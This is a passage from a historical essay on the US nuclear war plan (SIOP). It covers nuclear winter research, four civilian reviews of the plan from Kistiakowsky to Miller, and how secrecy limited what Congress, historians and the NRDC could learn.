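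Planners could reduce local fallout by exploding a weapon higher, but it would then leave no crater in a runway and put less pressure on a buried missile. Morse noted in 1957 that Air Force planners demanded a high probability of cratering runways. Decades later, studies by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that even very precise attacks on Russian nuclear forces would kill large numbers of civilians, because so many of the weapons would explode on the ground.

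### Nuclear winter

Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until the 1980s, so nobody could have criticised the first SIOP for ignoring it. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks described how smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate. The next year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled these effects in a study known as TTAPS, after their initials.

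Large fires in cities can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which helps keep it aloft for years. The ground below gets darker and colder. In the main TTAPS scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of weapons, land temperatures stayed below freezing for months. SIOP-62's full force alone carried more than one and a half times that megatonnage, but it would not necessarily have caused a worse winter, because the amount of smoke depends on what burns.

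Frankel and colleagues write that the idea that smoke from nuclear fires might affect the climate surprised the Defense Department's scientists. The department had no accepted way to calculate fire damage, so it was poorly equipped to notice this possibility.

Critics objected that the TTAPS model neglected clouds, handled rain poorly and relied on uncertain estimates of how much fuel a city contains. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the uncertainties were too great for a firm conclusion. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that later studies softened the most extreme predictions of cold but supported the view that a war between the superpowers would cool the whole planet catastrophically.

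Research on the climate effects of nuclear war revived in 2007, when scientists began to model smaller wars. Some found that a war between India and Pakistan using a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs could cause significant cooling worldwide. Others calculated that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their reduced arsenals, could cool the Earth as much as the last Ice Age did.

Ross shows that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe climate effects, while those at the American weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. He thinks this reflects the laboratories' interest in a strategy that keeps a first strike credible, since a country would have little reason to attack if doing so froze its own crops. Even if he is correct about that interest, the laboratories could still be right about how high soot rises.

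Congress asked for an independent review, which became the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined the research and set out four scenarios for future studies, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, but ran no models of its own. Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high. Some of the greatest uncertainties concerned the fires, including how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and whether a blast wave helps or hinders a fire. The National Academies recommended that American agencies organise systematic comparisons of the models.

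These uncertainties partly support the planners who said in 1961 that fire was unpredictable. They also show what the United States gave up by stopping its research on fire damage, although that research was meant to predict the destruction of targets and would not have answered every question about soot.

The United Nations is conducting a broader review. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* explains that the General Assembly set up a panel in December 2024, now made up of 21 scientists, to study the effects of nuclear war from the first days to decades afterwards. Ireland and New Zealand sponsored the resolution and were still promoting the panel's work in April 2026 (Nakamitsu 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The new study, the UN's first of this kind since 1988, is due in 2027 and will cover radiation as well as climate, whereas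 Congress left fallout out of the American study.

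## Four reviews by officials who gained access

Four times between 1960 and 1991, civilians who had not written the SIOP tried to examine it with the backing of a president or a Secretary of Defense. Their attempts are a rough test of whether officials tolerated the plan's excesses only because they could not see them. If so, a reviewer who did see them should have been able to get them removed. The first reviewer saw a great deal but changed almost nothing. Only the last review made the plan much smaller, and it finished as the Cold War was ending.

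### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986), George Rathjens, an assistant to Eisenhower's science adviser George Kistiakowsky, described how the first review began. As he understood it, the Navy feared that the new plan would strengthen its rival, the Air Force. Admiral Burke worked through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide until Eisenhower ordered an inspection. Rathjens warned that he found it hard to separate what he had known then from what he had read since.

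Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, went to Omaha in November 1960. He carried a letter from Eisenhower that gave him "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense". General Power and his staff cooperated only because of that letter, according to the National Security Archive.

Rathjens spent a couple of days there alone, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA for two or three more. At the end of one visit he had time to spare, so he asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that seemed most like Hiroshima, and looked up which weapons the plan assigned to it. He remembered one weapon of four to four and a half megatons, about 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and three backups of over a megaton each.

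That comes to more than seven megatons. Three months later, the planners told McNamara they would assign such a city about one-thirtieth as much. They may have answered honestly, since they gave him the yield their damage rules required, while Rathjens had looked up what they had actually assigned from an arsenal full of very large bombs. But a Secretary of Defense who relied on their answer would have badly underestimated the attack.

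Kistiakowsky reported that the damage rules might "result in overkill" and create unjustified demands for more forces. He thought it excessive to aim five weapons at a military target in a retaliatory strike, perhaps because the bombers based there would already have left. He also doubted that the follow-on force would be needed if the United States struck first, because the alert force alone would do such extensive damage. Rathjens noticed that the Pentagon had asked for roughly 90 percent destruction and that the planners in Omaha had treated the figure as a minimum.

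Even so, Kistiakowsky called the plan the "best that could be expected under the circumstances" and advised putting it into effect. He believed the planners had followed their directives, so the directives had to change first. Rejecting the plan would also have left the separate commands with their old, overlapping plans.

Eisenhower was visibly upset by the findings and expressed doubts about Power. Rathjens expected a new commander at SAC within a week, "but nothing happened." He attributed this mainly to the president's temperament, though Eisenhower was also near the end of his term. Rathjens pointed out that both Eisenhower and his Secretary of Defense could have changed the guidance.

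Instead, Eisenhower sent the report to Secretary Gates, who passed it on to the Joint Chiefs and the planners in Omaha on 20 January 1961, his last day in office. The Air Force did not reply until March, and mainly disputed a statistical comparison in an appendix. The Chiefs' own staff considered that error minor and recommended waiting for the planners' comments, which came in June. By then SIOP-62 had been in force for months. Power told the Chiefs in February and again in June that the existing guidance would also do for the next plan. In July he said he could go ahead with it if no new guidance reached him by 1 August.

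Power was less protective of secrets when he wanted to persuade a committee that the country needed the B-70, a proposed bomber. Only two members had clearance for satellite photographs, so he cleared the rest himself and showed them what he said were future Soviet missile sites. Rathjens saw railway spurs and roads in remote areas but no proof of missiles. He later heard that Power had "had his wrist slapped" for this. Power could show secret evidence when it suited him and demand a presidential letter when it did not, which gave him considerable control over what his reviewers learned.

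### McNamara's options and Kaysen's alternative

McNamara had the authority that Eisenhower had chosen not to use, and he had years to use it. In March 1961 he told the Chiefs to review how the Omaha staff was organised and how it planned. That spring his deputy asked commanders how they could hold back a reserve, avoid cities and centres of government, or leave whole countries out of an attack.

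The Chiefs and Power responded by listing the flexibility they thought the plan already had. Commanders could, for instance, recall bombers after launch or redirect the follow-on force before the order to execute. They argued that they could not yet spare cities because too few American weapons would survive a Soviet attack. The naval officer Gerry Miller also insisted, in WGBH's *Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986*, that even the early SIOPs contained options beyond massive strikes. These options were of little use to a president who wanted a small attack. According to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, the White House memorandum of September 1961, nobody could selectively hold back parts of the alert force once it had launched.

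That memorandum summarised the work of Carl Kaysen, who had looked for an alternative during the Berlin crisis. Kaysen worried that fighting around the city might spread until Kennedy felt he had to use nuclear weapons. Under SIOP-62, American forces would then attack Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would attack American cities in return. He proposed a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States, with most American weapons held in reserve to deter the Soviets from using their remaining weapons.

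He assumed that 88 aim points would be enough to cover the air bases, staging bases and missile sites. The first wave could leave out 26 staging bases, which left 62 aim points. Of these, 42 lay close together, so 21 bombers could hit two each within twenty minutes. The other 20 needed one bomber each. That made 41 bombers, which would have to reach their first targets within fifteen minutes of one another. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace.

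Kaysen expected an attack with one-megaton bombs exploding in the air to cause fewer than a million Soviet casualties, and probably not much more than 500,000. The Joint Chiefs' June estimate for the full SIOP was over 100 million.

Kaysen's plan depended on small groups of bombers flying in undetected at low altitude. He cited intelligence on the weakness of Soviet low-level radar, but no one had tried such a raid, and a few surviving Soviet bombers could still have destroyed American cities. He admitted in the memorandum that any estimate of the damage to the United States was rough. A president who believed he could disarm the enemy with 55 bombers might also have been more willing to try.

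The memorandum also explained why the military preferred a rigid plan. Officers believed the Soviets would strike cities whatever the United States did, and would always be able to launch something. They thought winning meant coming out ahead of the Soviet Union, however great the losses. They also worried that if an attack destroyed American headquarters, surviving crews with several alternative plans might not know which to follow. An enemy who learned of the alternatives might also be less afraid. Most of these were judgments about how a war would go, so someone could read the entire SIOP and still share them.

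The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October, three months late. It divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear forces, Task II covered other military targets outside cities, and Task III covered military forces and selected industry in cities. A president striking first could order Task I alone, or Tasks I and II. On warning of a Soviet attack, he could order Task I, Tasks I and II, or all three. He could also withhold attacks on China or any Soviet ally.

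Task I resembled Kaysen's idea, but the guidance required planners to favour the fifth and largest option, which struck everything, whenever the options competed for forces. They assigned forces last to the third option, a retaliation against nuclear forces alone, because the Chiefs thought it unlikely to be used. General Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it. The guidance also required that Task III have enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

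The planners had about eight months and no additional staff to build SIOP-63, though early estimates had put the work at twice that of SIOP-62. The Chiefs approved the plan on 19 June 1962 after two days of briefings. McNamara saw it "in part" the next day, according to the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, and accepted it without revision. One insider later described SIOP-63 as "five choices for massive retaliation." The National Security Archive found that its successor, SIOP-64, still included a retaliatory option meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

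McNamara's advisers, many of them from RAND, were among the most capable analysts in the country, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain this result. McNamara had also decided not to push the military too far. In NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, Fred Kaplan described an argument over how many long-range missiles to build. Bundy wanted to halve McNamara's figure of 1,200 because it rested on estimates of Soviet missiles that satellites had since disproved. McNamara answered that the Joint Chiefs wanted 2,000 and that he couldn't go lower without provoking a rebellion. Both men knew the estimates were wrong, but Kennedy let McNamara win.

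The case fits a wider pattern of civilian deference to the military. *Principals with Agency* (2022) examines policy disputes over special forces, cyber operations and nuclear strategy, and concludes that civilians defer whether or not the military has nearly all the information.

### Kissinger's search for smaller options

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, received their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. The briefing startled them, partly because they could not imagine using any of the options in a real crisis. That May, Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president asked many questions about the "kill results" and evidently worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths."

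The plan by then was SIOP-4, which kept the basic design of SIOP-63. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, gives the size of its five options in 1971:

| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | Nuclear forces and high-level command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| First strike | The same, plus other military targets | 3,500 | 2,200 |
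| First strike | All of these, plus cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliation | Nuclear, command and other military targets | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliation | All of these, plus cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The largest option used only about 30 percent more weapons than the smallest. In 1961, Kaysen had thought 88 aim points were enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Ten years later, the smallest option used 3,200 weapons. Some of that growth was unavoidable, because the Soviet Union had since built many more missiles and the option also covered China. But the president still had no limited option for responding to a limited attack.

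Kissinger asked the Pentagon for a smaller attack option. The Joint Chiefs replied in 1969 that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum. A separate Pentagon study found that the country could carry out a prepared attack, but that its command centres were unlikely to survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war.

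In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha for briefings on the plan. General Bruce Holloway, who commanded SAC and directed the planning staff, cabled Washington that the briefings had gone well and that Kissinger had shown interest in the plan's flexibility. He added that "certain aspects of the SIOP" had been "deliberately not gone into". He did not explain in the cable what he had left out or why. The reason may have been that Kissinger had no place in the chain of command, but he was the president's principal adviser on the subject and had come to find out what the president could order.

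Kissinger was harder to satisfy than Holloway thought. On the telephone with Elliot Richardson at the State Department that day, he sounded doubtful about "limited options" that used an enormous number of missiles. He had also questioned SAC's claim that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile could shoot down ballistic missiles. "I made them back up," he said. But he could not question a part of the plan that Holloway had left out of the briefing.

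Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger raised what he called the "horror strategy" in July 1970 and asked for a study. A few weeks later, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, ordered an analysis from the Joint Chiefs. A White House report that drew on this analysis concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force. An attack therefore could not do much to protect the United States, however many weapons it used. It could still damage 70 percent of the industry that supported the Soviet and Chinese war effort.

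Real progress came from inside the Pentagon. In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, a physicist who directed the department's research, to lead a panel on whether the war plans were flexible enough for a crisis. The panel kept the existing options as "major attacks" and proposed adding selective and limited ones. If a war could not be stopped early, the new aim would be to reduce the enemy's remaining military power and ability to recover, instead of simply destroying population and industry. Kissinger's staff told him about the report that July, when the Joint Chiefs were already reviewing it. Kissinger's aide Philip Odeen wrote that the subject had "for too long" been "out of the President's control."

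Foster also led the wider government review that followed in 1973, although Odeen had recommended that the White House chair it. Kissinger had been Nixon's adviser for four and a half years by that August, when he complained at a meeting that having only the option of killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality". A general from the Joint Staff warned him that new options might take up to two years. Kissinger asked, "Is this on paper?" when the discussion turned to targets in China, which he was courting as a partner against Moscow.

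The doubters also had good arguments. William Colby, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviets might escalate because of a misunderstanding. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, doubted the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. State Department planners feared that small options would make leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but he disagreed with much of it.

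Nixon signed the directive on 17 January 1974. It ordered a wide range of limited options, and James Schlesinger, the new Secretary of Defense, issued detailed guidance in April. The first plan based on that guidance, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing and after his resignation. The guidance set firm requirements for the major attacks but described the limited ones only in general terms. Planners could still seek a 90 percent damage expectancy, or more for some attacks, and they continued to leave fire damage out of their calculations.

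Tannenwald (2020), in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, a review of Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, writes that SAC did not follow the guidance on limited options, and that even the smallest attack turned out to be massive. One reason may be that the people who wrote the guidance seldom talked to those who applied it. A former SIOP planner quoted by the Naval Submarine League said his staff had "rarely" exchanged ideas with the civilian authorities.

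### Miller's count of weapons and targets

Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civil servant, began the fourth review in the mid-1980s because he could not find those limited options in SAC's briefings, as Kaplan told NPR. Successive Secretaries of Defense had asked for them. The reforms of 1985 to 1988 brought the plans closer to what presidents had ordered, according to the National Security Archive.

A formal review followed. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started it in November 1989, and it finished in May 1991, according to *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* credited military leaders with requesting it, one of whom thought the nuclear forces had "grown almost mindlessly". A small team of senior civilians did the work, with little involvement from the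 White House. Miller's earlier questions and the formal review were probably successive stages of one effort, which would explain why accounts name different originators.

The team reviewed the weapons and targets directly, and some of the excess was easy to see. Kaplan reported that SAC had assigned 17 weapons to a bomber base inside the Arctic Circle that the Soviets could use for only a few months a year. It had also aimed 69 warheads at one missile-defence site near Moscow. Americans learned after the Cold War that the site could not have shot anything down.

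Kaplan has given two figures for Moscow as a whole. In the interview he said that 500 one-megaton weapons were aimed at the city. In the book, as quoted in Perkovich's *The Bomb Still Ticks* (2020), Miller's colleague Gil Klinger drew a fifty-mile circle around Moscow and counted 689, many with a yield of more than a megaton. The 689 includes weapons of every size aimed inside the circle. The 500 could be the number of larger weapons among them, the number aimed at the city proper, or a round number Kaplan gave from memory. The book's figure is the better one to use because Kaplan explains how Klinger got it.

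The circle contained about one weapon for every eleven square miles if fifty miles was its radius, or one for every three if fifty miles was its diameter. The total was far higher than the 80 or so weapons that the first SIOP had assigned to greater Moscow.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* recounts how such numbers built up. A factory, a railway yard and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow all lay within reach of a single weapon, but three people had separate instructions to destroy them. The damage rules multiplied the waste, because if each target needed three weapons, the planners would assign nine when three might have been enough.

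Grouping installations into target islands, as planners did in 1960, should have prevented this duplication, but the demand for options may have made grouping harder. If a president must be able to attack the ministry without attacking industry, planners have to assign the factory a separate weapon. Some of the duplication may therefore have come from the flexibility that McNamara and Kissinger had requested, though that flexibility hardly explains 69 warheads on one site.

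The reviewers didn't need advanced mathematics to notice any of this, but they did need the whole target list and time to go through it, which neither Kistiakowsky nor Kissinger had. The planners had the list too, but each worked on only part of the attack. Their commander, General Jack Chain, who led SAC until early 1991, regarded a long list as a reason for more weapons. He told Congress, "I need 10,000 weapons because I have 10,000 targets."

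His successor, General Lee Butler, had pressed for reform as head of planning for the Joint Chiefs. He promised to review every target and every weapon proposed for it, a review he called "my sanity check". Kistiakowsky had needed a letter to get Power's cooperation, but Butler now held Power's old posts and could give the order himself.

By Kaplan's account, the United States had about 12,000 strategic weapons at the time, and the review reduced the requirement to 5,888. Miller's team achieved this by asking only how many weapons each target required, without questioning what the policy said the country should be able to destroy. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, planners dropped the targets in Eastern Europe, and the requirement fell to about 3,000.

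### Access and the end of the Cold War

By Kaplan's numbers, closer scrutiny accounts for most of the reduction. He describes the removal of about 6,100 of the roughly 9,000 weapons cut, or two-thirds, before he introduces the collapse of the Soviet bloc as a factor. The arms treaty then under negotiation cannot explain that first cut either. The Los Angeles Times expected the treaty to leave the United States with about 9,000 weapons, far more than the 5,888 that Miller's team thought necessary.

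By the newspaper's count of targets, however, political change accounts for around half the deletions or more. The review removed well over 1,000 of some 8,500 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 of those removed were in Eastern Europe, such as steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. Both counts can be right, because cutting the weapons aimed at a bunker from four to two does not remove a target. But Kaplan's figures depend heavily on his interviews, and his starting figure of 12,000 weapons is the size of the arsenal, which may have been larger than the old rules required.

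Miller started looking for the limited options during the Cold War, and the first reforms came before the Berlin Wall fell, so access helped even when the Soviet Union was a full-scale enemy. However, the easing of the damage rules had to wait until budgets were falling and Eastern Europe was no longer hostile. Cheney, Bush's Secretary of Defense, was willing to spend time on the details, and the White House backed him.

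Kistiakowsky had found the same kind of overkill thirty years earlier, when the services were competing to build more missiles and bombers. Another month in Omaha probably would not have let him halve the plan. The end of the Cold War would not by itself have revealed the 69 warheads aimed at one site. Access let the reviewers find the excess, and the political change, along with a sympathetic commander at SAC, made it much easier to remove. Kaplan thinks Miller's work also helped persuade the military to accept the arms treaties that followed, so access and political change reinforced each other.

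After the Soviet Union dissolved, Cheney again gave the war plans to a very small group of senior Pentagon officials to review, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, although others inside and outside the department thought the questions were beyond the group's expertise. The planners regained the initiative in 1993, when Strategic Command, SAC's successor, produced a study of future forces called Sun City. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), the study largely determined the outcome of the government's nuclear review the following year.

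| | Kistiakowsky, 1960 | McNamara and Kaysen, 1961–63 | Kissinger and Foster, 1969–74 | Miller, Cheney and Butler, mid-1980s to 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Eisenhower, at the Navy's urging | McNamara; Kaysen worked at the White House | Kissinger; Laird set up the Foster panel | Miller began it; Cheney and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made it formal |
| What they could open | Briefings and weapon assignments in Omaha | Briefings and part of the finished plan; Kaysen had target totals and tactics | Descriptions of options and weapon totals; SAC held some matters back | Individual targets and the weapons assigned to them |
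| Technical skill | High; scientists who knew the weapons | High; many analysts from RAND | Mixed at the White House, high on the panel | High, with full-time knowledge of the plans |
| Time | Four or five days in Omaha | About eighteen months to SIOP-63 | Five years to the directive | About six years |
| What they found | Overkill, and one plan for both first strike and retaliation | A rigid plan, and a possible attack with 55 bombers | Five options, all using more than 3,000 weapons | Duplicated targets, 69 warheads on one site, 689 weapons around Moscow |
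| What changed | Almost nothing directly | Five options and more ways to spare countries | Guidance for limited options, then SIOP-5 | Required weapons fell from about 12,000 to 5,888, then to about 3,000 |
| What did not | Damage rules and Power's control | The size of the attacks | High damage requirements; major attacks stayed massive | Planning and review stayed within a small group |

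## What Congress, historians and independent analysts could learn

The officials behind those four reviews had clearances and the backing of a president or a Secretary of Defense. Everyone else had to rely on leaks, old files and whatever the Pentagon chose to tell them. Outsiders eventually learned much about how the planners worked, and they estimated the size of the arsenal almost exactly. But they never obtained a target list, so they could not find the kind of waste Miller's team found.

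### The first public accounts

American newspapers apparently did not print the plan's name for thirteen years. The earliest mention the National Security Archive knows of is in a New York Times article by Seymour Hersh, published on 9 December 1973. Hersh reported that the White House had feared Ellsberg had given away the country's most closely held targeting secrets, contained in the SIOP. The public therefore first heard of the plan because officials were afraid it had leaked. Ellsberg had copied notes on the war plans, so they had some reason to worry, but he had not published them.

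A much fuller account appeared in June 1975, in a paper on nuclear strategy by Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND. He wrote it for a commission that Congress had set up under the diplomat Robert Murphy to study how the government conducted foreign policy. It described the planning staff in Omaha, how they produced the SIOP, and how hard it was to design limited attacks that would work. Rowen knew this from years in government and as a consultant. Readers had to trust his choice of what to include, because outsiders couldn't check it.

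In 1976 the magazine Aviation Week reported that SAC was moving away from a "massive nuclear belch" towards more flexible attacks, and U.S. News & World Report published further details the next year. The Washington Post first mentioned the SIOP in May 1985, in an article by Thomas Powers. Rowen's study had been public for ten years by then, so secrecy cannot be the only reason the newspaper had ignored the plan.

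### The Burke papers

In 1981 the government still followed President Carter's rules on secret documents, which provided for a systematic review of papers more than twenty years old. That summer the Navy's reviewers opened Admiral Burke's files on the SIOP. Two doctoral students, David Rosenberg of the University of Chicago and Fred Kaplan of MIT, went through them. The Navy's archive restricted copying so tightly that they had to take notes.

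The Navy reclassified the files soon after, and in 1982 the Reagan administration tightened the rules for releasing old documents. When Rosenberg and Kaplan published their work in 1983, nobody could check it against the originals. But their notes agree closely on one important number, the explosive power of the alert force, which Rosenberg put at 2,164 megatons and Kaplan at about 2,100.

Closing the files again did little for security once the main findings had been published. It may have protected details that neither man had written down or published, but it also prevented other historians from correcting any mistakes the two men had made.

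The Navy reopened some of the files in 1996 and later closed them again to process the whole collection. In between, the National Security Archive copied the most important papers, except for one that was missing. This was the record of a telephone call in which Eisenhower's naval aide told Burke about the president's concerns. Rosenberg had used it in his 1983 article, and it was probably the source for Eisenhower's remark that the plan frightened the devil out of him. If so, one of the best-known judgments on the SIOP now depends on what a student copied down in 1981.

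### Eight years to confirm that China was a target

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, obtained better evidence than notes by persuading the government to declassify most of the briefing that General Lemnitzer gave Kennedy in September 1961. He published the text in 1987. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opened the briefing by explaining that the plan was for attacking "strategic targets in the Sino-Soviet Bloc".

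Nine years later, government reviewers treated the same phrase as a secret. In 1996 the National Security Archive received a set of Joint Chiefs papers it had requested on the creation of the SIOP, with every reference to the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as the target cut out. The reviewers had also removed the 75 percent rule for delivering weapons, references to pre-emptive attack, and even the general kinds of targets. The Archive appealed, and the Defense Department took eight years to reply. In 2004 it released all of these details except the kinds of targets.

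The department had already released much of what it was withholding. Around 2000 it declassified a passage in the planning staff's history that listed the main kinds of targets, but in 2004 it cut the same list from another paper. The reviewers also removed a quotation of Eisenhower's 1959 war policy from General Shoup's complaint about China, although the State Department had published that policy and the Archive had told them so in its appeal.

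This happened outside the SIOP too. In 2009 the National Security Archive published several versions of the same documents on subjects such as the 1973 Middle East war and missile defence. Pentagon reviewers had cut passages, sometimes very long ones, that earlier reviewers had released in full.

If the reviewers had been judging each fact by the harm it could do, they should usually have made the same decision about it each time. They probably considered each paper separately, without checking what was already public, and cut whatever looked sensitive. The Archive suspected that some officials were also uneasy about admitting that the United States had planned to attack cities. Embarrassment could explain some of the other cuts, such as the passage showing that SIOP-62 broke the Joint Chiefs' limits on radiation. That passage stayed secret until the government's appeals panel intervened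 in 2009. But embarrassment would not explain keeping secret in 1996 that China had been an enemy in 1960.

The reviewers had a better case for withholding the damage percentages. Planners were still using a 90 percent standard decades after the first SIOP, so an adversary could have learned something about the current plan from an old rule. It is harder to defend withholding how the 337 aim points outside the Soviet Union had been divided among China, Eastern Europe and other countries, which Burr says reviewers were still doing even after the panel's decision.

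Piecemeal releases also made it easier for specialists to make mistakes. In 2007, the total number of aim points in the SIOP-62 history was still secret. Burr wrote that earlier releases put it at around 1,700, but a cable the Archive had already published gave 1,060. He may have confused it with the number of weapons in the alert force.

### What Congress's auditors were shown

Members of Congress could not check General Chain's claim about how many targets he had. Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich asked GAO to describe how the Pentagon chose its targets. GAO gave them a classified account in August 1991 and published an unclassified version the next month.

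The Pentagon did not let the auditors see its policy documents or the details of the plan. They worked from manuals, an overview briefing and interviews, and warned that this limited how well they could verify officials' description of the process. Their examples of targets, such as tank factories and railway yards, came from a Senate hearing on the 1981 defence budget.

Congress, historians and independent analysts still learned a good deal about how the plan was written. The Secretary of Defense's guidance on using nuclear weapons was less than twenty pages long. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs expanded it into about 250 pages, in Annex C of the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan. The staff in Omaha then took about eighteen months to turn those pages into a SIOP. The chairman and the Omaha staff therefore added most of the detail after the Secretary had signed his part.

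The Defense Department confirmed that GAO's description was accurate, apart from a few minor points, and it probably was accurate about the official procedure. The auditors reported that a computer model chose aim points where the smallest possible weapon would do the required damage, and that selected civilians in the Secretary's office regularly oversaw the process. But neither the model nor the oversight had prevented the waste that Miller's team had just found. GAO learned that his review had led to significant changes but did not learn what they were.

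Congress ordered an update twenty years later. This time GAO asked for the president's guidance from 2002, the chairman's from 2004 and the secretary's from 2008. The Pentagon did not provide any of these documents or the war plan. Instead, it wrote information papers and gave briefings, which the auditors checked by interviewing officials, mostly from the offices that had prepared the material.

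Even so, GAO found that the chairman's guidance was eight years old, and officials admitted they should have updated it after the Secretary issued his in 2008. An auditor can spot an overdue revision by comparing dates, but needs to see the plan itself to learn how many weapons are aimed at a bunker.

### Senator Kerrey's request

Bob Kerrey, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, tried to see the plan directly. He was well placed to ask, having spent eight years on the Senate Intelligence Committee, four as vice-chairman. He believed the United States had several thousand more strategic weapons than it needed.

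On 15 June 2000 more than half the Senate attended a closed briefing on the SIOP in the Capitol. Admiral Richard Mies, the head of Strategic Command, and Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave only an overview. Kerrey asked why senators could not have the details. In a letter of 11 October to Defense Secretary William Cohen, Kerrey (2000) listed the answers he had received since the briefing.

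| Reason for refusing | Kerrey's objection |
|---|---|
| The briefers had not brought the detailed data | They could hold another meeting |
| Some people in the room had no clearance for it | Those people could leave |
| Only a "gang of twelve" in the House and Senate had clearance | He had belonged to it and had never received the briefing |
| Only the congressional leadership received the briefing | The Senate's leaders had not received it |
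| The Secretary of Defense decided who received it | Cohen told him that this was wrong |
| Only the heads of the two parties on the Armed Services Committees had access | At least one of them had not been briefed |

His accounts differ slightly. In *Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a Senate speech on 30 June, Kerrey (2000) said the third answer was the Senate leadership and the members of the Armed Services Committee. Both versions were wrong, because members of both groups told him they had never received the information.

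*Senator Kerrey Blasts Nuclear Targeting Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2000) made the letter public in December. When the trade newsletter Inside the Air Force asked who was allowed to see the plan, Cohen's spokesman said he presumed it was people with a need to know, but was "not aware of any published guidelines". In *Kerrey Rebuffed, Frustrated In Attempt To See Nuclear Targets Plan* (Smalley, 2000), a congressional source said that Cohen had seemed sympathetic and had admitted not knowing the reason for the restrictions. The source blamed some of the confusion on the fact that "no one has ever asked before."

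The Pentagon could have made a reasonable case for refusing. Kerrey wanted every member of Congress to have access to the details, and a secret shared with 535 politicians would probably soon leak. A small group of members could have examined the plan at much less risk, but officials never offered him such a group, and several wrongly believed that one already existed. That mistake was dangerous because officials who think Congress is checking the plan have less reason to make sure someone else is checking it.

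Kerrey's best argument was that members of Congress could read the president's directive on targeting but, without seeing the plan, could not tell whether the planners had obeyed it. This was a reasonable concern, because SAC had departed from its instructions on limited options in the 1970s.

Kerrey left the Senate without an answer. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing on the Nomination of Donald Rumsfeld for Secretary of Defense* (2001), Senator Mary Landrieu raised his complaint and asked for something narrower, a review by committee leaders and senior members of the Intelligence Committee. Rumsfeld replied that access was the president's decision. Without seeing the target list, Landrieu could not judge what Rumsfeld had told her a few minutes earlier, that the arsenal could shrink only so far and still cover "the kind of target list that rational people think is appropriate".

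### The 2001 simulation

In his June speech, Kerrey had suggested that citizens could work out much of what they needed to know from public information. His example was a single Trident submarine, which could deliver 192 weapons of 100 to 300 kilotons each, or 19 to 58 megatons in total, within an hour of receiving an order. He argued that experts could openly assess the damage these weapons would do and ask whether it would be enough to deter an attack.

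The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) published a far more ambitious study in 2001, *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan: A Time for Change*. Its analysts built their own computer model of an American attack on Russia, using data on American weapons, Russian targets, the known effects of nuclear explosions, the weather, and where Russians lived. Such a model can match weapons to targets, calculate the damage around each explosion, project where the wind would carry the fallout, and count the people in its path.

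The analysts examined an attack on Russia's nuclear forces in detail. They treated each type of target separately: missiles in silos, on roads and on railways, submarine bases, bomber bases, weapon stores, weapon factories and command centres. They found that fallout from even a very precise attack would kill many civilians, which bears directly on the SIOP's smaller options. Since McNamara's time, planners had offered presidents attacks on nuclear forces as a way to spare cities. The NRDC could test that idea without the secret plan, because silos and airfields are hard to hide and the physics of fallout is public.

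But the analysts had to choose the targets and assign the weapons themselves, because they could not know which installations were on the real list, how many weapons each would receive, or exactly what damage the president's guidance required. This probably made their plan more sensible than the real one. An analyst designing a realistic attack would hardly aim dozens of warheads at one missile-defence site, so this kind of simulation could show that a reasonable plan would be terrible, but not that the actual plan was wasteful.

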